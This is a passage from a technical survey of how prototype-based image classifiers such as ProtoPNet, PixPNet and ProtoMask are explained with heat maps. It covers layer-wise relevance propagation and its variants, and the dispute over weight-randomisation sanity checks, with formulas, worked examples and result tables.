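Low values are easier to interpret than high ones. If a targeted attack can't change the score, random changes of the same size are very unlikely to. But the background may still matter when the value is low, because replacing a forest with open water would change the background far more than the attack is allowed to.

The measures also lack a baseline. A drop of 24% would be easier to interpret alongside the drop from an equally strong attack inside the box. If that attack lowered the score by 90%, the box would fairly summarize where the prototype is sensitive, but if it lowered the score by only 30%, the box would be nearly arbitrary.

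Schlinge and colleagues made the test milder by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 outside the box instead of searching for the most damaging change. This noise is closer to what a poor camera would produce. They also drew the box from a PRP map, so a large change in their version is evidence against the PRP map rather than the upscaled one.

A separate test used whole photographs with small shifts in brightness, contrast and colour, 5% noise, light compression and a little blur. For ProtoPool, the location of the highest value moved much more than the overall pattern of the similarity map, which stayed relatively stable. One would expect this when several cells have nearly the same value. In a picture that marks only the highest cell, the mark can then move to another part of the bird after a change that a person would hardly notice.

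### Training the network to ignore the rest

Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training that leave the backbone's layers as they are. The first is an alignment loss, an extra penalty. The network processes a photograph and computes the similarity map of a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class. The method then blacks out the parts of the photograph outside the top 10% of the enlarged map, and the network processes the photograph again. The penalty is the distance between the two similarity maps, multiplied by a weight. The second pass makes training about 40% longer on average.

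The second change is masking augmentation, which adds almost no training time. It selects one to six random rectangles in half of the training photographs and either fills them with grey or noise or overlays noise on them. Each rectangle is 10% to 50% of the photograph's width and height. The network has to recognise the bird from what remains, which discourages it from relying on distant pixels.

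The results for ProtoPNet, with a weight of 10 for the alignment loss, are uneven:

| Training | Birds: activation change | Birds: accuracy after attack | Cars: activation change | Cars: accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.7% | 68.2% | 28.4% | 78.1% |
| Masking only | 5.0% | 77.0% | 28.3% | 77.8% |
| Alignment loss only | 2.9% | 66.5% | 1.7% | 78.5% |
| Both | 1.7% | 74.0% | 1.3% | 86.4% |

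On the birds, masking alone removed about four fifths of the activation change and also raised the accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. Masking did not help ProtoPNet on the cars, but it helped TesNet on both collections.

The alignment loss lowered the activation change on both collections, but on its own it did little or nothing to improve accuracy under attack. The attacked prototype kept its score, but the attack could change the overall prediction as easily as before. Only the combination improved both measures on both collections.

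Other networks improved less. With both methods, ProtoPool's activation change fell only from 11.2% to 8.4%, and its location change stayed at about 30%. A weight of 10 together with masking lowered ProtoTree's accuracy on unaltered photographs from 82.5% to 72.4%, although a weight of 1 did not cause such a drop.

These methods also train the network on a task similar to the test, since the training and the test both repeatedly alter the area outside a region and reward a stable result. A better score afterwards therefore partly reflects a general gain in robustness. The theoretical receptive field hasn't changed, so every pixel can still influence every position, and a stronger attack might succeed where the one in the test failed.

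### A backbone with a smaller receptive field

In their network PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues cut the backbone off at an earlier layer, so that each position in the feature map depends on a smaller part of the photograph. To choose where to cut, they trained many backbones on a small subset of ImageNet and looked for those with the best accuracy at a given mean receptive field size.

Their receptive-field algorithm goes through the network layer by layer and records exactly which rows and columns of the photograph each position depends on. It handles branches and skip connections as well as simple stacks of layers.

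The software uses these records to build the heat map, which starts with zeros everywhere. It fills the whole receptive field of each cell in the similarity map with that cell's similarity, and keeps the highest value where fields overlap. This method doesn't interpolate or assume that the grid has the same arrangement as the photograph. If someone transposed the feature map, the records would be transposed with it, and the heat map would not change.

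The cost is accuracy. These are the results on uncropped bird photographs, with field widths calculated from the rule above:

| Backbone | Width of receptive field | Mean receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut after the 4th pooling layer | 76 pixels | 9.69% | 75.3% |
| VGG-16, cut after the 4th pooling layer | 100 pixels | 15.7% | 76.4% |
| VGG-19, cut after the 4th pooling layer | 124 pixels | 22.8% | 77.1% |
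| VGG-13, cut after the 5th pooling layer | 156 pixels | 33.5% | 78.1% |
| VGG-16, cut after the 5th pooling layer | 212 pixels | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, cut after the 5th pooling layer | 268 pixels | 70.4% | 80.1% |
| ResNeXt, cut after the 3rd block | wider than the photograph | 100% | 81.8% |

Accuracy fell by 6.4 points from the largest receptive field to the smallest. Some of that drop may come from the shallower networks having fewer layers, regardless of their receptive fields. On the cars, accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 86.4% with a mean receptive field of 70% to 80.1% with a mean of 16%.

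Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only prototype network that truly localises to object parts. That is fair for the versions at the top of the table, but the most accurate version has a mean receptive field of 100%, so their objection to ProtoPNet applies to it too.

PixPNet's small receptive field provides a guarantee that no training method can. In the VGG-13 version, a prototype's best match depends on at most 76 × 76 pixels. Changing only pixels outside that square can't lower the match, though it could create a better match elsewhere, which would raise the score. The attack by Sacha and colleagues would therefore fail if the box covered the whole receptive field.

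The guarantee makes the map coarse. The 76 × 76 square covers 11.5% of the photograph, over twice the area that ProtoPNet marks, whereas upscaling would have drawn the same cell as a 16 × 16 square. With the VGG-16 version that reaches 79.8%, the central cell's field covers 90% of the photograph, so marking it is correct but gives the viewer almost no information.

The map does not measure which pixels inside the field mattered. Carmichael and colleagues shade each field with a bell curve so that the centre ranks above the edge, basing this choice on work by Luo and colleagues. The shading does not move the marked region, but it improves PixPNet's results in tests that add pixels back in order of importance, especially for large fields. It is a reasonable guess based on networks in general, so it would look the same whether the prototype had responded to the eye or the beak within the field.

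PixPNet also makes some changes unrelated to location, including replacing the final layer's weights with a plain sum of the ten similarity scores for each class and tuning its settings on a separate set of photographs. Carmichael and colleagues found that ProtoPNet's code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, which would somewhat inflate its published accuracy. The 6.4-point difference within the table is therefore a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost with a small receptive field than any comparison with ProtoPNet's published figures.

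### Giving the backbone one crop at a time

Another approach keeps a deep backbone and limits its input. *ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) first runs a segmentation model, which divides the photograph into regions such as a bird, its head or a branch. It then cuts out a rectangle around each region, enlarges it and passes it separately through a ResNet-50. Each crop produces a single feature vector. A prototype's score is its best match among the crops, and the rest works much as in ProtoPNet.

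Each input is now a single crop, so even a receptive field that covers the whole input covers only that crop. A prototype that matches the head crop can't have responded to a branch in the opposite corner of the image. There is also no grid to enlarge. Meinert and colleagues use PRP to show which parts of a crop mattered, and any error in the resulting heat map stays within the crop.

In Meinert and colleagues' experiments, accuracy did not suffer when SAM 2 was the segmentation model. ProtoMask classified 73.0% of the birds correctly, while ProtoPNet reached 68.6% on photographs cropped to the bird and 63.5% on uncropped ones. Both networks used the same training routine, which was not tuned for each network. With a different segmentation model, SLIT, ProtoMask reached only 60.1%, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the regions. It also needs more computation, because their setup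 with SAM 2 uses 11 crops for the bird photographs. The backbone therefore runs 11 times instead of once, in addition to the segmentation.

The bigger weakness is that many prototypes represent the whole bird, one of the few regions that the segmentation finds reliably. Most other regions vary from one photograph to the next, so a crop of the wing in one picture may have no counterpart in another. The boxes marked for the five best-matching prototypes in a photograph differed by only 22% on average, against 55% for ProtoPNet, measured in the same way as location change. A score for how consistently a prototype marks the same body part was 6%, against 47% for ProtoPNet on cropped photographs. A crop of the entire bird excludes much of the background but hardly narrows down which part of the bird the prototype responds to.

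Pixels outside a crop can also affect the score in one indirect way. The segmentation model processes the whole photograph, so a change in the background could alter the regions it finds, and therefore the crops that reach the backbone.

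## Tracing a score back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces a score backwards through the layers that computed it, so a position in the feature map does not have to match the same place in the photograph. In a thought experiment by Carmichael and colleagues, a backbone swaps the rows and columns of its feature map. LRP's backward pass would undo that swap on its way to the pixels.

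Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat the score as a fixed amount to be shared out. The output neuron starts with the whole score, called its relevance. The software divides this among the neurons in the layer below and repeats the division layer by layer until every pixel has a share. The total should stay the same at every stage:

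score = sum of relevance in the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels.

This requirement is called conservation. The method works on a finished network and needs neither retraining nor outlines of the objects in the pictures.

### Dividing the relevance of one neuron

Neuron j multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_ij to get the contribution z_ij = x_i · w_ij. It adds the contributions and a constant called the bias to get the total z_j, then applies an activation function such as ReLU to z_j.

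Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1, weights 1 and −0.5, and no bias. The inputs contribute 2 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5. Suppose the neuron has also received a relevance of 1.5 from the layer above, which must be divided between the two inputs.

Conservation allows more than one way to divide the 1.5. Splitting it in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions would give 1.2 and 0.3, which add up correctly. But the second input would then seem to have raised the output, when in fact it lowered the output. Bach and colleagues give a similar counterexample and define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

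The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions:

R(i ← j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.

The first input gets 2 / 1.5 × 1.5 = 2 and the second gets −0.5. An input usually feeds many neurons, so its relevance is the sum of the shares it gets from all of them. The activation function doesn't appear in the formula, so the rule also works for activation functions that have no derivative.

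The bias can also receive a share of the relevance, which never reaches a pixel. With a bias of 0.5, the neuron's output would be 2. If its relevance were also 2, the inputs would still get 2 and −0.5, and the remaining 0.5 would be lost. In networks with biases, the basic rule therefore conserves the total only approximately, unless the software spreads the bias's share over the inputs.

The basic rule has trouble when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If they are 2 and −1.99, their sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into shares of 200 and −199. The ε rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

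R(i ← j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 18.2 and −18.1. They add up to only 0.09, so the rule has absorbed 91% of the relevance. A larger ε makes the map's values less extreme but loses more of the score.

The αβ rule handles positive and negative contributions separately:

R(i ← j) = (α · z⁺_ij / z⁺_j + β · z⁻_ij / z⁻_j) · R_j, with α + β = 1.

Here z⁺_j is the sum of the positive contributions and z⁻_j is the sum of the negative ones, each including any bias of that sign. Neither sum can come close to zero through cancellation. The two factors control how much weight the map gives to evidence for and against the output. This is how the rules divide the relevance of 1.5 in the first example:

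| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| ε rule with ε = 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.375 | 1.125 |
| αβ rule with α = 2, β = −1 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| αβ rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Bach and colleagues also allow α = β = 1/2, which would give each input 0.75, crediting the second input even though it lowered the output. Later users of the rule usually require α to be at least 1, which rules this out. The positive-only version in the last row produces clean maps, but critics object that it ignores all evidence against the output.

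### A separate rule for the pixels

The rules above assign no relevance to an input with the value zero, because its contribution is zero whatever its weight. This is reasonable for a hidden neuron, where zero usually means that a feature is absent, but it makes little sense for a pixel, because a neuron can respond to black pixels.

The input-layer rule, which comes from a related method called deep Taylor decomposition, compares each pixel with the lowest possible value l and the highest possible value h. It replaces the contribution z_ij in the basic rule with

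z_ij − l · w⁺_ij − h · w⁻_ij,

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative (the other one is zero). For a positive weight, this expression measures how far the pixel lies above the darkest value. For a negative weight, it measures how far the pixel lies below the brightest value.

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a neuron that responds to a dark stripe beside a bright one might have a weight of −1 on a black pixel and 0.5 on a white pixel. The basic rule gives all the relevance to the white pixel. The input-layer rule gives the black pixel a contribution of 1 and the white pixel 0.5, so the black pixel gets two thirds of the relevance.

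### Prototypical relevance propagation in three steps

LRP normally starts from a class score, but Gautam and colleagues start from the similarity score of a single prototype and propagate it back to the pixels in three steps.

**From the score to the grid.** The best-matching cell of the similarity map receives the entire score, and the other 48 cells receive nothing. This is because Bach and colleagues treat the maximum as the limit of a series of averages that give more and more weight to large values. Each cell's share is proportional to its value raised to a power p, which grows along the series. Two cells with the values 3 and 2 would get 60% and 40% of the score at p = 1, about 98% and 2% at p = 10, and 100% and 0% in the limit.

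**From the cell to the channels.** The cell holds a vector with, say, 128 entries, one per channel. For each channel c, PRP takes the squared difference d_c between the vector's entry and the prototype's entry and computes

γ_c = 1 / (d_c + ε), with ε = 0.0001.

Each channel's share of the relevance is its γ_c divided by the sum of all the γ values (plus ε again, which hardly matters here).

If there are only two channels, with squared differences of 0.01 and 0.04, the total squared distance is 0.05. ProtoPNet's formula then gives a score of log(1.05 / 0.0501), or about 3.04. The channels' γ values are 99.0 and 24.9, so the first gets about 80% of the relevance (2.43) and the second about 20% (0.61).

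**From the channels to the pixels.** The remaining layers are ordinary backbone layers. PRP applies the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 to the convolutional layers and the input-layer rule to the pixels.

These formulas can't give a pixel negative relevance. If a leaf covers part of a beak and weakens the match, the PRP map can't show the leaf as evidence against the match. The pixel values add up to roughly the similarity score, so a map for a score of 0.3 is much fainter than one for a score of 6.5 unless the software rescales the colours.

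Gautam and colleagues also use the same rules to explain a class score. They divide the score among the prototypes with the ε rule, add up the relevance from all prototypes at the feature map, and trace it back to the pixels as before.

### What the second step assumes

The similarity score depends only on the total squared distance, which was 0.05 in the example. The score doesn't determine that the first channel should get four times as much relevance as the second, and equal shares would also satisfy conservation. Gautam and colleagues chose to give the most relevance to the channels that match most closely, which is a sensible reading of "this looks like that".

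It has odd consequences. Adding a third channel in which the vector and the prototype have exactly the same value leaves the score at 3.04, but the new channel gets almost 99% of the relevance. This would happen even if the feature were absent from both pictures, making the shared value zero.

On the prototype's own training picture, every channel matches exactly, because projection copied the prototype from that picture. The second step therefore divides the score of 9.21 equally among the 128 channels, giving each 0.072, and any differences between pixels come from the backbone's layers.

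### Explaining one cell or showing every match

An upscaled ProtoPNet map and a PRP map of the same photograph can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things. The upscaled map shows how well the prototype matched at each grid position. PRP shows which pixels produced the value at the best-matching position, so when both wings of a bird match, it traces only the better match.

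A PRP map can still mark separate regions, because a single cell usually depends on a large part of the photograph. Gautam and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on traffic signs after adding a yellow square to half of the stop signs in the training set. For one prototype, the PRP map of a test picture marked both the yellow square and the letters "ST". Both regions belong to one match, whereas two regions in an upscaled map would suggest two matching cells. Enlarging only the best cell, as ProtoTree does, always gives one connected blob.

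A PRP map and ProtoPNet's standard picture differ both in the cells they include and in how they get from the cells to the pixels. PRP and ProtoTree both start from the best cell alone, so comparing their pictures better isolates the second difference.

The backward pass could also start from all 49 cells at once, with each cell's similarity as its relevance. The rules allow this because they divide each part of the relevance independently. But many weak matches can outweigh a strong one. In a map with one cell at 6.5 and 48 cells at 0.3, the weak cells would together contribute 14.4, more than twice as much as the strong match. A useful version would need a threshold or a separate map for each strong match.

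In the journal version of their paper (2023), Gautam and colleagues report that one PRP pass takes 0.71 seconds and bilinear interpolation takes 0.001 seconds. They consider the difference negligible because heat maps are needed only after training. But computing heat maps for ten prototypes on each of the 5,794 test photographs in the bird collection would take more than 11 hours with PRP and about a minute with interpolation.

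### SmoothGrad times input

Another way to trace a score back to the pixels is to compute its gradient with respect to each pixel, which any deep learning library can do without special rules. A method called gradient times input multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value to give a simple estimate of the pixel's contribution.

This method is closely related to LRP. In the first example, the output's gradient with respect to the two inputs is the weights, 1 and −0.5. Multiplied by the inputs 2 and 1, they give 2 and −0.5, the same result as the basic rule. Xu-Darme and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for whole networks with ReLU, LRP with the ε rule is equivalent to gradient times input when ε is very small. In the backbone, PRP's positive-only rule and input-layer rule therefore set it apart more than the idea of passing relevance backwards does.

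*Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes LRP as an evolution of such gradient methods, which often suffer from numerical instability and gradient shattering. Shattering means that the gradient changes erratically between almost identical pictures. For example, as brightness increases, the slope of a score might alternate between 5 and −3 over tiny, equal ranges. The score's average slope would be 1, but the gradient at any single point wouldn't show that trend.

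SmoothGrad reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the photograph. In the example, the average would be close to 1. Xu-Darme and colleagues applied it to the score of the best-matching cell:

1. Make ten copies of the photograph and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 20% of the range of pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of the best cell's score for every copy and average the results.
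3. Multiply the average by the original pixel values.
4. Average over the three colour values of each pixel, drop the sign and blur the map slightly with a 5 × 5 filter.

They also applied the fourth step to the PRP maps. Because this step drops the sign, the finished map can't distinguish pixels that raised the score from pixels that lowered it.

The noise is essential on a prototype's own training picture. The match there is perfect, so the score is at its maximum and no small change can raise it. The plain gradient is therefore zero at every pixel, and a heat map made from it would be empty. The noisy copies don't match perfectly, so their gradients are not zero.

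PRP and the gradient can also rank the channels differently. In the example with two channels, the unsquared differences are 0.1 and 0.2, so the gradient shows that the score is twice as sensitive to a small change in the second channel. PRP gives the first channel four times as much relevance because it assigns more relevance to channels that already match well.

Multiplying by the input gives no importance to a pixel whose value is zero, however strongly the score depends on it. The input-layer rule avoids this problem. Many networks subtract the average colour of the training pictures from each photograph, so zero often stands for a medium tone.

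PRP took about 1.4 times as long as SmoothGrad with ten copies, or roughly as long as 14 gradient computations if the copies ran one after another. SmoothGrad's running time grows with the number of copies, so with 50 copies it would have been slower than PRP.

### Concept relevance propagation

PRP needs a network with prototypes. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, developed a similar method for the hidden units of ordinary networks. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), published in a journal in 2023, treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a detector for some concept, such as fur. It works as follows:

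1. Start from a class score, such as the one for "dog", and run LRP down to the layer of interest.
2. Set the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero.
3. Continue with LRP from there to the pixels.

Suppose the first step assigns a relevance of 3 to the fur channel, 1 to an eye channel and a total of 2 to the remaining channels. If we ignore losses to biases, the heat map for fur adds up to 3, so fur contributed half of the dog score of 6. The maps for all the channels add up to the ordinary LRP map.

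For a photograph of a northern flicker, a North American woodpecker, the ordinary map mainly marked the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It couldn't show whether colour or shape mattered. CRP separated the map into channels, which Achtibat and colleagues used example pictures to interpret as red spots, black eyes, dots on the torso and stripes on the wings. The channel they interpreted as dots contributed most.

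CRP starts from a particular class and explains how a channel contributed to it, positively or negatively, whereas PRP starts from a prototype's match and explains why it occurred, regardless of how the match affected the network's output. In a ProtoPNet, if one applied the basic rule to the final layer and PRP's rules below it, the CRP map for a prototype would be its PRP map multiplied by the prototype's weight for the class.

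The starting point matters because a channel can be active without supporting the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels of a VGG-16 network that all respond to buttons or keys. On pictures of remote controls and laptops, the channels' activation maps were partly similar, so upscaling them would give similar heat maps, but their relevance maps differed. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons received positive relevance, while a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were reversed.

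Achtibat and colleagues apply the same idea to choosing example pictures. Researchers usually illustrate a channel with the pictures that activate it most. Relevance maximisation instead selects the pictures in which the channel contributed most to a class score. In the most activating pictures, one group of channels seemed to detect white strokes. The most relevant pictures showed that the network used these channels to detect written characters, including watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles and mops. One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could harm legitimate predictions.

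They also tested whether the explanations help people. Workers on an online platform, 25 per method, judged from explanations whether a classifier relied on a black border around the picture. With CRP maps and example pictures, the workers were right in 89% of the cases where it did and 73% of those where it did not. With Grad-CAM, which enlarges a coarse map, they were right in 75% and 53%. Workers using integrated gradients, another gradient method, did little better than guessing.

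Plain LRP did worse than Grad-CAM in the study, so tracing relevance to individual pixels did not by itself make the explanations more useful for this task. CRP's advantage may come partly from the example pictures, which the other groups did not see. The workers found the detailed maps from LRP and integrated gradients the clearest and CRP's explanations the least clear, although they answered correctly most often with CRP.

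Researchers have since extended these methods to other kinds of networks. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists versions of LRP for recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies CRP to networks that locate or outline objects. In these networks, the backward pass can start from the score of a detected object instead of a class score for the whole picture.

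*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) puts LRP and CRP into a common notation based on walks, which are paths through the network that visit one neuron per layer. LRP gives each pixel the combined relevance of all walks between that pixel and the output. CRP includes only the walks that pass through the chosen hidden neurons.

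## Where relevance propagation goes wrong

Unlike upscaling, LRP uses the network's weights on its way back to the pixels. This is an advantage only if the heat map changes when the weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested heat maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and drawing the maps again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't show what the trained network learned.

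### Scrambling the weights

The largest experiment used Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Adebayo and colleagues randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the last layers to the first, and compared the heat map after each step with the original.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps of a bird looked the same no matter how many layers had random weights. This method computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU layer on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation by Grad-CAM, also failed.

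With gradient times input, the bird's outline was still visible after several steps, but the signs of the pixel values had changed. The rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights, though the maps remained similar if the signs were ignored. The outline survives because the method multiplies the gradient by the photograph, and a photograph's main shapes stay visible even when it is multiplied by random numbers. This affects the SmoothGrad maps that Xu-Darme and colleagues made for prototype networks, since they multiplied by the input and then dropped the signs.

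Grad-CAM passes the test of whether a map changes when the network's weights are randomized, but its maps could still mark the wrong place. ProtoPNet's upscaled maps should also pass, even when they highlight the wrong square, because random weights change the 49 values in the similarity map.

### Why positive-only rules lose information

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP and other methods that modify the gradient's backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues had not tested LRP. With α = 1 and β = 0, LRP's maps for a VGG-16 network hardly changed when the later layers' weights were replaced with random ones. Sixt and colleagues also computed maps for different classes with the trained network intact. For one photograph, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

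A small example shows why. Suppose a layer and the one below it have two neurons each. The first upper neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30% to the second. The second upper neuron passes them 40% and 60%. These shares form a matrix with the columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). To trace relevance through several layers with the same shares, we multiply the matrix by itself. After two layers, the first entry is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.61, which is the share of the first top neuron's relevance that reaches the first bottom neuron.

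| Layers | All relevance starts at the first neuron | All relevance starts at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 3 | 0.583 and 0.417 | 0.556 and 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |

After five layers, the starting point makes almost no difference. If the two upper neurons were the scores for "cat" and "dog", their heat maps would be nearly the same.

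In a real network, the matrices differ from layer to layer, but under the positive-only rule none of them has a negative entry. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. They picture the columns of the first matrix as the edges of a cone. Each further multiplication mixes these columns with positive weights, so the new columns stay inside the cone and form a narrower one.

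The proof requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Columns at right angles would mean that two upper neurons pass their relevance to entirely separate groups of lower neurons, so it doesn't mix. Convolutional layers are partly like this because each neuron passes relevance only to its own neighbourhood. The channels at one position therefore mix faster than distant parts of the image.

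Negative shares can prevent the convergence. Under LRP's basic rule, one upper neuron might pass on shares of 2 and −1 and the other −0.5 and 1.5. Each pair adds up to 1, but each layer multiplies the difference between the two starting points by 2.5. A limited amount of negative relevance isn't enough, though, and the common setting α = 2, β = −1 still converged in the experiments. Settings with much more negative relevance could avoid convergence, but their maps were noisy.

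Sixt and colleagues measured the effect by placing two unrelated sets of random relevance values at a late layer and tracing both back. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the positive-only rule gave them a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. Of the modified methods they tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It compares the network's response to the input picture with its response to a reference picture, and it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other.

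### The dispute over randomisation tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomization test is a poor way to rank methods. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do worse than gradients on that test. But when Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the regions picked by LRP and guided backpropagation mattered more to the class score than those picked by gradients.

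They give two reasons for the disagreement, the first being that the usual similarity measure favors noisy maps. It depends on whether two maps have high and low values in the same places, so two unrelated patterns of random dots show almost no similarity, which counts as a nearly perfect result in this test. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them in this test.

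The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can either, whatever its weights. In a ResNet, the skip connections also carry values around a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful heat map should have stayed similar too.

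Strong activations also tend to remain important when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron has two equal-sized groups of inputs, and every input in the first group is ten times as active as every input in the second. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's total exceeds it in only about 3% of random draws of the weights.

The result of a sanity check also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), DeepLIFT and every method that left the gradient unmodified reacted to random weights.

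Binder and colleagues still accept randomisation as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. Their objections rule out using the similarity values to rank methods, but they do not explain why the maps for the cat and the dog were identical. That comparison kept all the network's trained weights and changed only the class, so structure left over from a half-randomised network can't be the cause. The similarity measure's bias towards noise can't make two maps identical either.

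The blurring test does not refute the convergence argument either, because a map can mark the right object and still look the same for every class, particularly in photographs with a single object. In addition, one of Binder and colleagues' versions of LRP adjusts the amount of negative relevance for each neuron, so their good results may not apply to the positive-only rule.

Newer work supports the concern about positive-only rules. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, study what remains in the map when the weights have little effect. They prove that in a network with one large hidden layer of random weights, such a map approximates the input picture, so it can look sensible without any training. They interpret these maps as showing the input information that a network uses, rather than as scores for individual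 pixels, which is a more favorable interpretation than Sixt and colleagues give.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP, which traces relevance through streams with non-negative weights. After randomisation, SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper attributes this insensitivity to values that grow very large in these streams and outweigh the changes in the last three layers. This recent method fails in the same kind of way as PRP, though the two are different methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heat-map methods, lists failed sanity checks as the typical problem of methods that modify the backward pass.

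### Do different prototypes get different PRP maps?

PRP uses α = 1 and β = 0 throughout the convolutional layers, a setting that was among the fastest to converge in Sixt and colleagues' experiments. They found that the basic rule doesn't converge, because it matches the gradient. LRP's ε rule is equivalent to gradient times input, but that equivalence doesn't cover the positive-only rule PRP uses. The gradient's good results in randomisation tests are therefore not evidence that PRP would do well in them.

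Gautam and colleagues report no randomisation test of PRP in the main text of their paper, and Xu-Darme and colleagues did not run one. The closest evidence comes from a composite version of LRP, which uses the basic rule for a network's final dense layers and the αβ rule for the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomising the weights changed this version's maps, but mostly by making parts of them brighter or darker, while the details within each part stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged across the whole image.

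PRP starts from a single grid position, whereas LRP in these experiments starts from all 49, because an ordinary ResNet-50 averages over the grid before it classifies. This helps when two prototypes match best at opposite ends of the grid, since their relevance goes to different parts of the photograph and their maps can differ for that reason alone. But if both match best at the same position, their relevance differs only in how it is divided among the channels, and by the convergence argument most of this difference should disappear on the way to the pixels.

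Gautam and colleagues' pictures fit this prediction but don't prove it. For one photograph of a horse, the PRP maps of four prototypes mark the horse, its rider, the grass and a watermark. PRP clearly draws different maps for different prototypes, but these four features also lie in different places.

In their stop-sign experiment, all ten PRP maps of a test sign marked the yellow square to some degree. Gautam and colleagues conclude that all ten prototypes responded to the square. They may be right, and their experiments with removing prototypes also suggest that the square's influence was not limited to one or two of them. But prototypes that matched best at the same grid position could have similar maps even if they responded to different features there.

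A direct way to check whether a PRP map depends on the prototype would be to start PRP for several prototypes from the same grid position and compare the maps. A stricter check would divide the relevance among the channels at random, much as Sixt and colleagues did. If the map stayed the same, it would show which pixels contributed to that position, but not what the prototype matched there. It could still improve on upscaling when the grid position and the image region don't line up.

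### Relevance for features that are absent

PRP's channel rule assigns more relevance to channels that match closely between the two pictures, including those whose feature is missing from both. When many channels are close to zero, they can receive nearly all the relevance, leaving almost none for the features that are present.

Suppose the vectors have 128 channels. In eight of them, the feature is strong in both pictures, with a value of 0.9 in the photograph and 0.8 in the prototype. In the other 120, it is nearly absent, with values of 0.01 and 0.02. The squared differences are 0.01 and 0.0001, so each strong channel gets a γ of about 99 and each nearly empty channel gets 5,000. Together, the eight strong channels receive 0.13% of the relevance, and the other 120 receive the rest.

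Assigning some relevance to absent features is defensible, because the similarity score depends on the distance in all channels and would fall if one of those features appeared in the photograph. But an absent feature has no obvious location in the picture, and the next step of PRP still has to assign its relevance to pixels.

PRP's channel rule can give a large share of relevance to a channel that ReLU set to zero. Suppose the channel received contributions of 2 and −2.5. Ordinary LRP would give it no relevance, because it contributed nothing to the layer above. If PRP does give it relevance, the positive-only rule passes all of that relevance to the input that contributed 2. The heat map would then mark pixels that supported a feature even though the evidence against that feature was stronger.

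This criticism follows from the formulas, but neither Gautam and colleagues nor Xu-Darme and colleagues test how often the problem occurs, which depends on how many channels are close to zero in trained networks. One of PRP's two weaknesses also reduces the effect of the other. The more the backbone's layers converge, the less the division among the channels affects the finished map. An odd division then does less harm, but the map also contains less information about the particular prototype.

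A network that compares vectors by multiplying them entry by entry would avoid the problem, because a channel with the value zero then contributes zero to the similarity and LRP's basic rule gives it no relevance.

### One network, several heat maps

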